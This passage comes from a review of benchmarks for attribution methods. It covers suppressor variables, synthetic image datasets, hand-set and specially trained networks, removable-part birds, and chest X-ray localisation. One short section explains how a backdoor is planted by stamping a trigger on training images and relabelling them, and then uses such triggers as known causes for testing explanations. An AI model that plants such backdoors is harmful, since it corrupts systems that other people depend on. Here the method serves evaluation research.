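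Researchers also disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the independent version for almost all purposes, because the inferring version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the inferring version for risk management, because the independent version tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that the inferring version is true to both the model and the data, so there is no need to choose between them. It suggests the independent version for a court case and the inferring version for a hospital. Both versions mark x2, so choosing between them does not settle the question about suppressors.

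Part of the disagreement is about what "using" an input means. Haufe and colleagues note that in an example equivalent to this one, the model's output is statistically independent of x2. If the hum in the room gets louder, both microphones pick it up and the output stays the same. But if someone edits only the recorded value of x2, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues correctly describe the effect of a change in the world, while their opponents correctly describe the effect of a change in the model's input.

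Marking x2 is right if the reader wants to know what could break the model, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know what is related to the label, because the map looks the same in both cases. *Feature salience* (2026) applies this to watermarks. Attribution maps alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark as a shortcut to the label or only to remove unwanted variation. A model that relies on a shortcut may fail on images without the watermark, but a model that uses a suppressor need not, just as x1 − x2 still equals z if the hum disappears from both microphones.

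### Four tasks and three backgrounds

XAI-TRIS extends the problem to images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each dataset has 40,000 images, 36,000 of them for training. The classes depend on two grey shapes on a noisy background, a T and an L, each made of four square blocks. There are four tasks, two of which were described earlier. In the linear task, each image has either a T in one fixed place or an L in another. In the XOR task, every image has both shapes, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness. The multiplicative task uses the linear task's positions, but the shape scales the background's values up or down instead of adding to them. In the moving task, the T or L appears at a random position and in one of four rotations.

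The target region covers both shapes' positions in every task except the moving one, where it covers only the shape present. The blocks are 8 × 8 pixels in the fixed tasks and 4 × 4 in the moving task, which gives prevalences of 12.5% and 1.6%. Clark and colleagues also blur the shapes' edges and include the blurred margin in the target. By a rough calculation, this widens each shape by two pixels on every side and raises the prevalences to about 21% and 4%. The chance value of mass accuracy is therefore about five times as high in the fixed tasks as in the moving one.

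The background is white noise, in which every pixel is independent, or correlated noise, or a grey photograph from ImageNet. To make the correlated noise, Clark and colleagues smooth white noise with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. Except in the multiplicative task, each image is then

α × shape + (1 − α) × background

Clark and colleagues chose the signal strength α separately for each task and background, aiming for the networks to reach at least 80% accuracy. The table shows the chosen values, with the accuracy of a convolutional network in brackets.

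| Task | White noise | Correlated noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (90%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.10 (94%) |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 (100%) | 0.04 (99%) | 0.30 (91%) |
| Moving | 0.575 (100%) | 0.375 (100%) | 0.60 (100%) |
| XOR | 0.10 (100%) | 0.10 (100%) | 0.20 (100%) |

In the XOR task, no pixel of the T is related to the label on its own, because the T is lighter than the background in half of the images of each class and darker in the other half. The T is informative only in combination with the L, just as x2 is only in combination with x1. A strict test of each pixel alone would therefore exclude the T from the ground truth, along with the suppressors. Clark and colleagues say the task's target matches the statistical definition, under which a pixel is important if it is related to the label, but they also accept features associated with the label "by construction", which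 covers the T.

### How a better model can get a lower score

On a correlated background, a pixel inside the shape contains the shape's signal plus noise, and a pixel just outside contains nearly the same noise. These two pixels correspond to the earlier x1 and x2, and a network can detect the shape more accurately by subtracting the outside pixel from the inside one.

The effect on the score depends on how strongly the noise in the two pixels is correlated. Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both pixels. If the correlation is c, the best linear model is x1 − c × x2. A map that shows these weights exactly has a mass accuracy of 1/(1 + c), because only x1 lies in the target.

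| Correlation of the noise | Accuracy of the best model | Mass accuracy of its exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

The model improves from row to row, but the score falls by half even though the attribution map is perfectly faithful in every row.

The networks in XAI-TRIS seem to benefit from correlation in this way. In the linear task, the shape was weaker on correlated noise than on white noise, yet the accuracy of the simplest network, a linear classifier, rose from 89.7% to 100.0%. The networks may do some of the subtraction between pixels inside the target, such as the centre of a shape and its faded margin, which would not lower the score. But the best estimate of the noise would normally use pixels on both sides of the target's border.

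### Results for sixteen methods

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on the linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They scored the maps by mass accuracy, rank accuracy and earth mover's distance (EMD). They also scored four control maps that don't depend on the model: random values, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors.

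Scores were lower on correlated noise than on white noise in most cases, and the drop in mass accuracy was clearest in the moving task. No method was best throughout, and several did no better than the controls in some of the tasks:

- LIME did badly in every task, although it did better on an earlier version with images of 8 × 8 pixels.
- On correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods in the moving and XOR tasks. In the moving task, it had the best EMD score of all on the fully connected network.
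- PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the covariance approach to deep networks, did well in the linear and XOR tasks but worse when the shape moved.
- Permutation feature importance, which shuffles a pixel's values between images and measures the rise in error, had high mass accuracy in many tasks on the convolutional network but low mass accuracy on the fully connected one.

Clark and colleagues conclude that popular methods often fail to significantly outperform random maps and edge detectors. The strength of this conclusion depends on the score used. By rank accuracy, most methods beat the controls for most combinations of network and task. In the three fixed tasks, where the target is spread out, the EMD scores of good and poor maps can differ less.

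The Laplace filter succeeds because smoothing removes the sharp edges from the background, which leaves the outline of the shape as almost the only edge in the image. Correlated noise therefore makes the task easier for an edge detector, while suppressors lower the scores of faithful maps. The filter would mark the same outline even if the network had random weights, so beating it on this background is a poor test of whether a map reflects the model.

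Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on correlated noise to suppressors, but the signal strength often changed too. In the moving task, for example, α fell from 0.575 to 0.375, which made the shape fainter. They acknowledge that the strong signals in this task make the shapes unusually visible, and suggest keeping the signal strength constant in future. The XOR task allows a cleaner comparison, because α was 0.10 on both backgrounds and the networks were almost always right.

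The linear classifier makes it possible to distinguish the method's errors from the model's use of the background. Its gradient equals its weights, so the gradient map describes the model correctly, and any points the map loses come from the classifier's use of pixels outside the target. For the deeper networks, a tester would have to measure this use directly, for example by changing the background outside the target and recording how the output responds.

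The same caution applies to differences between networks. In the moving task, maps of the convolutional network scored much better than maps of the fully connected one, although both networks were accurate. Clark and colleagues warn that users may not realise how much explanations of equally accurate models can differ. Some of the difference in scores could reflect a real difference in how the two networks use the background.

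### Removing the correlations before training

If correlated pixels cause the drop, removing the correlations should reverse it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests this on the 8 × 8 version of the benchmark. The researchers applied five transformations that reduce or remove correlations between pixels and trained new networks on the transformed images. With three of the five, scores averaged over all 16 methods nearly returned to their level on white noise, although the gains varied between methods and networks.

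This supports the explanation based on suppressors, but the final prediction can still depend on them. One of the transformations, partial regression, replaces each input with the part of it that the other inputs can't predict. For the two microphones, it turns x1 into x1 − x2, which is z. The model then needs only this new input, and an attribution map assigns no importance to the second input. But the prediction still depends on the raw value of x2, which is now subtracted before the model instead of inside it.

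Partial regression worked perfectly in the two-input example but was one of the two least effective transformations on the images. The researchers conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against marking suppressors, especially when there are more sources of signal and noise than pixels.

### Shapes on picture-book backgrounds

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues published a dataset with busier backgrounds and often very small targets. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same set of scenes, and the test scenes differ from the training scenes. The networks were about 99% accurate.

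Domeniconi and colleagues argue that the background can't predict the class, so any attribution on it is definitely an error. The premise is sound, and it avoids a problem with ordinary photographs, where a bird may always appear among trees. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because x2 doesn't predict the class either, and attribution on it isn't necessarily an error. Using the same backgrounds for every class rules out shortcuts in the background, but not suppressors.

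Suppressors may matter less here than in XAI-TRIS. If the shapes are opaque, their pixels contain no background noise for a network to subtract. But a network still needs the surrounding pixels to locate a shape's edges, since a red square is invisible on an equally red background. Suppose a network detects a filled square of 8 × 8 pixels by comparing its outermost ring of pixels with the ring just outside. A faithful map that marks both rings evenly has a mass accuracy of only 0.44.

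The main purpose of the dataset was to find out which scores that need no target region agree best with a known one. Domeniconi and colleagues computed maps with ten attribution methods on four networks, and measured each map's agreement with the target by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = sum of (map × target) ÷ (length of map × length of target)

The target is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside, and the length is the square root of the sum of squared values. This score also depends on the prevalence π, the fraction of the image that the target fills. A constant map scores √π, which is 0.1 when the target fills 1% of the image and 0.5 when it fills 25%.

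They then correlated the cosine similarities with several existing scores and with ARCC, a new score that they propose. ARCC combines three measurements:

- Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method produces after the tester multiplies the image by the first one.
- Complexity is the share of the map that is active, so lower values are better.
- ROAD is a removal test that compares the network's confidence after disturbing the least relevant pixels and after disturbing the most relevant ones.

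The final score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three parts is poor:

ARCC = 3 ÷ [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD]

ARCC agreed best with the known targets, and Average Drop agreed worst. Average Drop is a common score that multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map of all ones gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, Average Drop was again the worst, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

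ARCC's advantage on the shapes may come partly from their size. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, while cosine similarity and complexity both penalise a map that spreads over the image. In one example, Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which made the map much more diffuse but kept the pixels in the same order. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Penalising spread helps when the target is small, but it can lower the score of a correct map when the target is large. A perfect black-and-white map with ideal coherency and ROAD would have an ARCC of 0.997 if the target filled 1% of the image, and 0.75 if it filled half.

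Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes to challenge coarse, blob-like maps. But they applied Grad-CAM++ and related methods at the end of each network's shallowest stage, where the grid is fine, rather than at the last layer, where people normally apply them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much lower the usual coarse maps score on small targets.

They tested their remedy, RefineCAM, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs without target regions and scored the results with ARCC. RefineCAM raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny. It also lowered the ARCC of Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks. Some of the gains may come from the score itself, because multiplying maps with values between 0 and 1 tends to leave fewer active pixels, which can raise ARCC even if the remaining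 pixels are the wrong ones.

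## Ground truth taken from the model itself

A designer who knows only the data has to infer from a network's accuracy which pixels it uses. Taking the ground truth from the network itself avoids this inference. Rao and colleagues did this for whole photographs in DiFull by disconnecting some of them from the class score. Other researchers have set every weight by hand, trained networks on data that fit only one rule, or removed parts of the input and measured the change in the output.

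### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues, whose two-image example showed that an accurate network can ignore designed features, set their network's weights by hand. Their main task is to name the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. The patches are triangles, squares or circles of random size, and about half of the pixels in each patch have the background colour.

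The network consists of additions and an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number x, the expression

above(i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. The difference above(N − 1) − above(N) is therefore 1 only when x is exactly N. A pixel's colour is three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network counts a match only if all three are right. Convolutional layers then add up the matches over the image, so the score for each colour is its number of pixels. A final step, softmax, turns the four counts into probabilities.

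The ground truth is 1 for every pixel of the winning colour, 0 for the background, and −1 for every pixel of the other three colours, which lower the winner's probability.

For the target that combines all four colours, Zhang and colleagues define precision as mass accuracy calculated with absolute values. To calculate recall, they rescale the map so that its largest positive value is 1 and its most negative value is −1, then add up the absolute attribution in the target and divide by the number of target pixels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5.

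This pass mark is easier to reach on large targets. A constant map has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which exceeds 0.5 when the target fills more than a third of the image. A map that marks exactly the right 1,000 pixels fails if one of them has ten times the value of each of the others. Its precision is 1, but rescaling reduces its recall to 0.10 and its F1 to 0.18.

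Some of the results depended heavily on settings:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with black as the reference colour and passed with the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same.
- LIME failed with one way of cutting the image into segments. It did best with segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the test ignored signs.
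- Grad-CAM passed for the winning colour, but only after Zhang and colleagues had blurred the target to allow for its coarse maps.

The half-filled patches put coarse methods at a disadvantage. A map that marks every patch evenly and nothing else has a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 can't exceed about 0.67.

### Agreement with removal tests

Researchers can also use a known ground truth to check the removal tests they use when they have no target region. Zhang and colleagues examined Insertion, Deletion and Sensitivity-N. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution, and Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and correlates the change in the output with the attribution of the removed pixels.

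Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on two versions of the colour network. In one, extra channels respond to any colour outside the designed set and disturb the counts, to imitate how trained networks can react unpredictably to unfamiliar images. They also built a simpler network that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. The table shows the reported rank correlations between each test's ranking of the methods and the F1 ranking. Where the printed ranks give a different correlation, the recalculated figure is in brackets.

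| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pixels | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Colours, with disturbance | 0.02 (−0.36) | 0.47 (−0.19) | 0.65 (0.02) |
| Colours, without disturbance | 0.42 (0.76) | 0.61 (0.67) | 0.81 (0.43) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unreliable when the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Both sets of figures seem to support this, but the F1 ranking differs between the two colour rows, using only the winning colour as the target with the disturbance and all four colours without it. Deletion ranks the eight methods in the same order in both rows, so the whole change in its correlation comes from the F1 ranking. Insertion's ranking changes, mainly because DeepSHAP moves from last place to first. The appendix gives conflicting accounts of whether the network in the last row still reacts to unfamiliar colours.

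The near-perfect agreement in the first row is not strong evidence either. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests because the output is a remainder. For Insertion and Deletion, they changed one pixel at a time and counted how often the output changed. This count equals the number of target pixels changed so far, so the adapted tests compare the map with the target region, as F1 does.

### How far a hand-set network resembles a trained one

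Zhang and colleagues argue that a method meant to work on every network of a certain kind has to work on their hand-set network, so a single failure shows that it doesn't work on all of them. They don't claim that a method which passes is faithful in general. The argument requires the hand-set network to be of that kind. One of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, comparable to a small trained network, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble one.

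The colour detector's response to a colour value is zero except within one unit of the right value, where it rises to a sharp peak. The slope changes abruptly at the peak, so it is undefined there, and the software's convention for ReLU at zero determines the gradient. For a white patch, the whole contribution that integrated gradients measures comes from the last 0.5% of the path from the background colour. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so some errors on this network may not occur on them.

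The ground truth also depends on which output the method explains. The count for the winning colour depends only on pixels of that colour, so a faithful map should leave the other patches blank. That colour's probability depends on all four counts. But if softmax uses the raw counts, a lead of 50 pixels brings the probability so close to 1 that removing one pixel makes no measurable difference. Zhang and colleagues explained the count with occlusion and the probability with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, so one mask can't be exactly right for both.

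### Networks trained on every combination of objects

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks in the usual way but controlled the rule the networks had to learn. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels, with white objects at random places on a black background. An image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box (10 × 10 pixels) and a small box (4 × 4 pixels), which gives twelve combinations, including the empty image.

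In two of the seven tasks, the label depends on one object, either the large box or the letter. In a third task, an image is positive only if it contains both boxes. The other four have conditional rules. In one, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every labelled combination. Accuracy was at least 90% on each combination and usually close to 100%. This is much stronger evidence than overall accuracy, because some combinations differ in only one object. Zhou and colleagues' random relabelling gives a similar guarantee for a single artefact, and Kim and colleagues' design extends it to rules that involve several regions.

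Even so, the accuracy check shows only how the answer changes when whole objects appear or disappear. If each letter always has the same number of white pixels, and the totals for the twelve combinations differ, a network could solve every task by counting white pixels. For the task with two boxes, it would answer "positive" for the three totals that include both. Removing the letter would never change its answer, so Kim and colleagues would count the letter as irrelevant. But erasing half of the letter could change the total to one for which the network gives a different answer, so a faithful map of this network would mark all the objects. There is no evidence that their networks worked this way, but the check could not rule it out.

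Kim and colleagues measured the shares of attribution on relevant and irrelevant objects separately. A method succeeded if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. Most methods succeeded on average in the two simple tasks. In the other five, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP scored lower. (DeepLIFT traces the difference from a reference output back through the network.) Integrated gradients marked nearly every object in the image, whichever rule the network had learned.

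The larger networks needed for the harder tasks could explain part of the drop, but the pattern was similar when Kim and colleagues used the same standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, for all the tasks. The reference image may also matter. In two of the conditional tasks, the empty black image has no label, so the network never learned what to output for it. A method that measures contributions relative to a black image then starts from an arbitrary value.

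The black background also helps some methods, such as input × gradient, which can't mark any of the background because black pixels have a value of zero. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and guided backpropagation lack this advantage, and they were the four that did badly even on the simple tasks. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst score fell far below one half, even on the simple tasks.

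The fixed threshold is also harder to meet when the target is small. The large box fills 2.4% of the image and the small one 0.4%. If all pixels outside the target receive equal attribution, a method needs a contrast of 40 to put half of its attribution on the large box and 255 to put half on the small one.

### Backdoors as known causes

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and relabelling them as a class the attacker chooses. After training, the network outputs that class whenever the trigger appears. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses the trigger as the ground truth. Its benchmark, BackX, computes an attribution map for an image that contains the trigger, replaces the marked pixels with those from the same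 image without the trigger, and uses the result to assess the attribution method.

Yang and colleagues propose four criteria for a benchmark:

- It should not change the network that the method explains.
- It should keep the test images similar to the training images.
- It should provide a ground truth against which to check the map.
- Its score should respond to changes in the map.

They award each benchmark up to one point per criterion, and BackX scores highest with 3.5. They criticise CLEVR-XAI, for example, because its object masks leave out shadows.

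None of the criteria concerns the size or shape of the target. A benchmark that used the same tiny square for every image could meet them all, although a method that did well on it might fail on a large or scattered target. Stamped triggers are usually small and compact, so they don't test how a method handles such targets. Some attacks instead blend a faint pattern into the whole image, which makes the whole image the target region.

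If two images differ only in the backdoor trigger, the trigger must cause any difference between the network's outputs. But a method that compares the image with a black one may legitimately give some credit to the rest of the photograph. The network may also respond to only part of the trigger. Replacing half of the trigger's pixels creates an image unlike either the clean or the poisoned ones, which weakens the guarantee that test images resemble the training images.

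### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, measure what a network uses by removing parts of an object. They render artificial birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of part designs. The importance g of a part is

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

where x is the image and f is the network's score for the bird's species. Removing a part reveals whatever lies behind it, so it leaves no unnatural hole.

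The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among them. The researchers also remove background objects to test whether the network uses them. Anyone using a benchmark based on accuracy alone has to assume the answer.

Hesse and colleagues score a map by adding up the attribution inside each part and computing the rank correlation between these sums and the measured importance. They rescale the result so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 means no relation and 0 means the opposite order. Part size can still influence this score, because a constant map ranks the parts by area and so scores above 0.5 if the network relies more on large parts.

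Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Every combination did poorly on this score, which suggests that methods can find important areas without showing how important each one is. BagNet had the best average across this score and the scores for completeness and for distinguishing between species. It scores small patches separately and adds up the results, which makes it unusually easy to describe with an attribution map. Among the methods that work on any network, integrated gradients had the best average. Grad-CAM and RISE often missed relevant parts, and Hesse and colleagues suggest this may be because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.

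### When removing one part changes nothing

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the network processes the parts individually. That assumption fails for the earlier classifier that needed only one of four identical pieces. With two inputs, this is an OR rule. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has an importance of zero, although removing both changes the output to 0.

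The table compares this rule with an AND rule, which needs both inputs, and with a network that adds half a point for each.

| Rule | Importance of each input, removed alone | Shapley value of each input | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half a point each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they are the same for all three rules. Removing one input at a time distinguishes the rules, but the resulting importances add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND. With the OR rule, a benchmark that uses g as ground truth would count any attribution to either input, including its Shapley value, as an error.

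The birds probably have a lot of this redundancy. The part designs allow 2,592 combinations, and Hesse and colleagues chose the 50 species at random. By a rough calculation, the four parts that remain after a removal still identify the species about nine times out of ten. In those cases, a network that learned the training labels perfectly would give the species the same probability as before, and g would be zero if f were a probability. But Hesse and colleagues use the score before it is converted to a probability, and that score can fall while the probability stays close to 1. Their importances may therefore show how much surplus evidence the network has, not whether it needs the part.

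Their separate completeness score partly avoids the problem, because one of its components gives full credit to a map that marks any set of parts sufficient to identify the species. A more thorough remedy is to render each bird with every combination of its five parts, which takes 32 images. The tester could then compute both the effect of removing each part alone and the Shapley values, but would still have to decide which is the right ground truth for a given method.

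### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording the distance from a fixed centre point. To find a part's importance, they removed the part from the bird, repeated the conversion and applied the same formula.

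The third dataset is a table with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2)

Here, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

The time series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, since g describes what the model does whether or not its answer is right. That is an advantage over benchmarks that infer the ground truth from the model's accuracy.

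The comparison covered nine methods, including LORE, which explains a prediction with simple rules learned from similar inputs, and two versions of T-SHAP, which applies SHAP to stretches of a time series. The main score, similarity, takes the smaller of the map's value and the true importance at each element and adds these up, giving 1 if the two distributions match exactly. If the true importance is spread evenly over a target region, a constant map scores π, the region's share of the elements. For the silhouettes, the table also shows the area under a version of the ROC curve, where chance performance gives 0.5.

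| Method | Similarity, silhouettes | ROC area, silhouettes | Similarity, time series | Similarity, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | not tested | 0.636 |
| Gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 | not tested | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
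| T-SHAP, windows | not tested | not tested | 0.424 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, regions | not tested | not tested | 0.386 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method works well on every kind of data. On the silhouettes, the ranking also depends on the score, with LIME last by similarity and first by ROC area. They explain that LIME's segments separate the bird from the background, which gives a high ROC area even if the map doesn't distinguish between the parts.

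The scores for the silhouettes vary widely between images. The similarity of integrated gradients averages 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, which is close to the maximum possible for a score between 0 and 1 with that average, so most images must have scored near 0 or near 1. The way the parts are removed may also cause problems, because setting an eye's pixels to the background value can leave a hole in the silhouette where the original rendering would show the body behind the eye.

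Plain gradients score well in the table largely because they and the ground truth both measure the effect of a small change in a feature. Integrated gradients measures the effect of raising the features from zero. For example, if the features are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their contributions measured from zero are 65%, 23% and 12% of the sum in the label rule. But lowering the first feature by one step barely changes the sum, because the sine curve is almost flat at 1. The shares for one-step changes are about 1%, 66% and 33%. Both sets of shares are correct, but the benchmark scores methods only against the one based on small steps.

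### Changing the target without changing the model

These designs let an experimenter vary the size and scatter of the target, but the published comparisons make little use of this. Zhang and colleagues drew patches of random size but did not report scores by size. Hesse and colleagues could render larger or smaller parts, but they designed the birds to test other properties. In the September 2026 extension, the bird's shape determines the size of each part and its share of the outline.

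Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of size. Their four conditional tasks form two pairs, and the tasks in each pair swap the roles of the large and small boxes, so the size of the relevant object changes while the logic of the rule stays the same. But they don't use the pairs to measure the effect of size, and each task has its own network, so a difference could also come from training. Backdoors have the same drawback, because a trigger of a new size or shape requires retraining. The distance between Kim and colleagues' two boxes varies across images given to the same network, which would allow a cleaner test of scatter, but they average over it.

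The hand-set network could separate the effects completely. It only counts pixels, so rearranging them changes neither its output nor the importance of any pixel. Its count would be the same whether 64 pixels of one colour formed a single block, formed 16 small blocks or were scattered one by one. The earlier blur example assumed a model that uses all 64 pixels equally, and this network is such a model. Running real attribution methods on the three arrangements would show how much of each method's score depends on scatter alone. Adding pixels of the same colour would change the prevalence, again without retraining.

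## Chest X-rays, brain scans and tissue slides

In medical images, an expert outlines the target region, and its size and scatter depend on the disease. Testers can study real networks and real variation this way, but a large finding may also be easier to detect, sit in a more predictable place and come in more pieces than a small one. This makes the effects of size and scatter harder to separate than in the designed benchmarks.

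### Ten findings on chest X-rays

CheXlocalize is a collection of expert outlines on chest X-rays, with a test set of 668 images from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding:

- lung opacity, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and edema (fluid in the lung tissue)
- atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and lung lesions
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung)
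- an enlarged heart and an enlarged central chest region
- support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers

Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and chose the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two radiologists gives a human reference score.

CheXlocalize tested seven attribution methods on DenseNet121: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. It also tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on ResNet152 and Inception-v4. To measure overlap (IoU), it converted each map into a region with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best separates high values from low ones. Its hit rate is the same measure as the pointing game. The main comparison includes only images that contain the finding and have a marked region, so that classification errors do not count against the maps.

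Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its average overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its average hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Localisation could be poor even when detection was good. For support devices, detection had an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the overlap was 0.163 and the hit rate 0.355.

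For consolidation, Grad-CAM's overlap was 128% higher than the radiologists'. This is probably due more to the outlines than to Grad-CAM, because consolidation has no sharp border and experts disagree about where it ends. The two groups of radiologists agreed best on an enlarged heart, and even there their overlap was only 0.72.

The researchers also found that overlap rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Part of this correlation comes from the method, which used every image and emptied the marked region whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off. An image with the finding but a low probability therefore had an overlap of zero. In a separate analysis of hit rates, without this step, confidence correlated with success for four of the ten findings.

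### Size, shape and number of instances

The CheXlocalize researchers then measured how four features of the outlines relate to Grad-CAM's scores. They rescaled each feature so that 0 is its lowest value for a given finding and 1 its highest, then fitted a separate straight line for each feature. The table shows the change in overlap along each line from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Definition | Change in overlap | 95% interval |
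|---|---|---|---|
| Size | area ÷ area of the X-ray | 0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation | long side ÷ short side of the tightest rectangle around the outline | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irregularity | share of that rectangle outside the outline | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
| Number of instances | number of separate outlines | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.010 |

Size, elongation and irregularity had similar effects on the hit rate. The number of instances had no significant effect on either score after correction for multiple tests. Its coefficient for the hit rate was −0.051 (interval −0.346 to 0.244).

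They repeated the analysis on the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists. Size and the two shape features were significantly related to the gap in overlap, and all four features to the gap in hit rate. The researchers and a radiologist looked through the maps together and noticed that Grad-CAM often merged several instances into one large area.

This analysis does not separate size from scatter, because each line uses one feature and ignores the others. A patient with fluid around both lungs has two instances and probably a larger total area than a patient with fluid around one. If size raises the score while scatter lowers it, the effects can partly cancel:

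observed effect of number = direct effect of number + (effect of size × increase in size that comes with number)

Suppose scatter has a direct effect of −0.3, size has an effect of 0.6, and relative size rises by 0.3 from the fewest instances to the most. The observed effect would then be −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.12, almost the same as the −0.115 in the table. So scatter could have a substantial effect even though the result for the number of instances is weak.

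Larger findings also score higher by chance. If a map marks a random fifth of the image, its expected overlap is about 0.02 for a finding that fills 2% of the image and 0.11 for one that fills 20%. Comparing Grad-CAM with radiologists doesn't remove the effect of size, because a radiologist draws a smaller outline around a smaller finding, while Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid stays the same.

The number of instances is also a crude measure of scatter, because it doesn't reflect how far apart the outlines are. When a finding had several instances, the researchers measured the shape of only the one with the longest outline.

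Elongation and irregularity may capture more of the relevant variation, because both tend to lengthen the border for a given area. Under the 5 × 5 blur used earlier, a strip of 32 × 2 pixels keeps 0.39 of its attribution, compared with 0.72 for the 8 × 8 block of the same area. A smaller block of 4 × 4 pixels keeps 0.49, so a compact target can also lose attribution just because it is small. Fitting size, border length and number of instances together would help separate these effects, as would comparing findings in one piece with findings of the same total area split into several pieces.

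### The same outlines with a different network

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) used the same outlines to test a network that produces its own attribution map. The network cuts an X-ray into 8 × 8 patches and runs the same classifier, EfficientNetV2-S, on each patch separately. It averages the patch scores for each finding and converts the average into a probability. The patch scores form the map, and because they are combined only by averaging, each score shows exactly how much its patch contributed. Shifting the image several times and averaging the resulting maps gives a smoother map.

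MedicalPatchNet detected the ten findings about as well as an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S that processes the whole image, with mean areas under the ROC curve of 0.907 and 0.908, respectively. The table compares the hit rates of MedicalPatchNet's maps with those of Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. The scaled version multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability of the finding.

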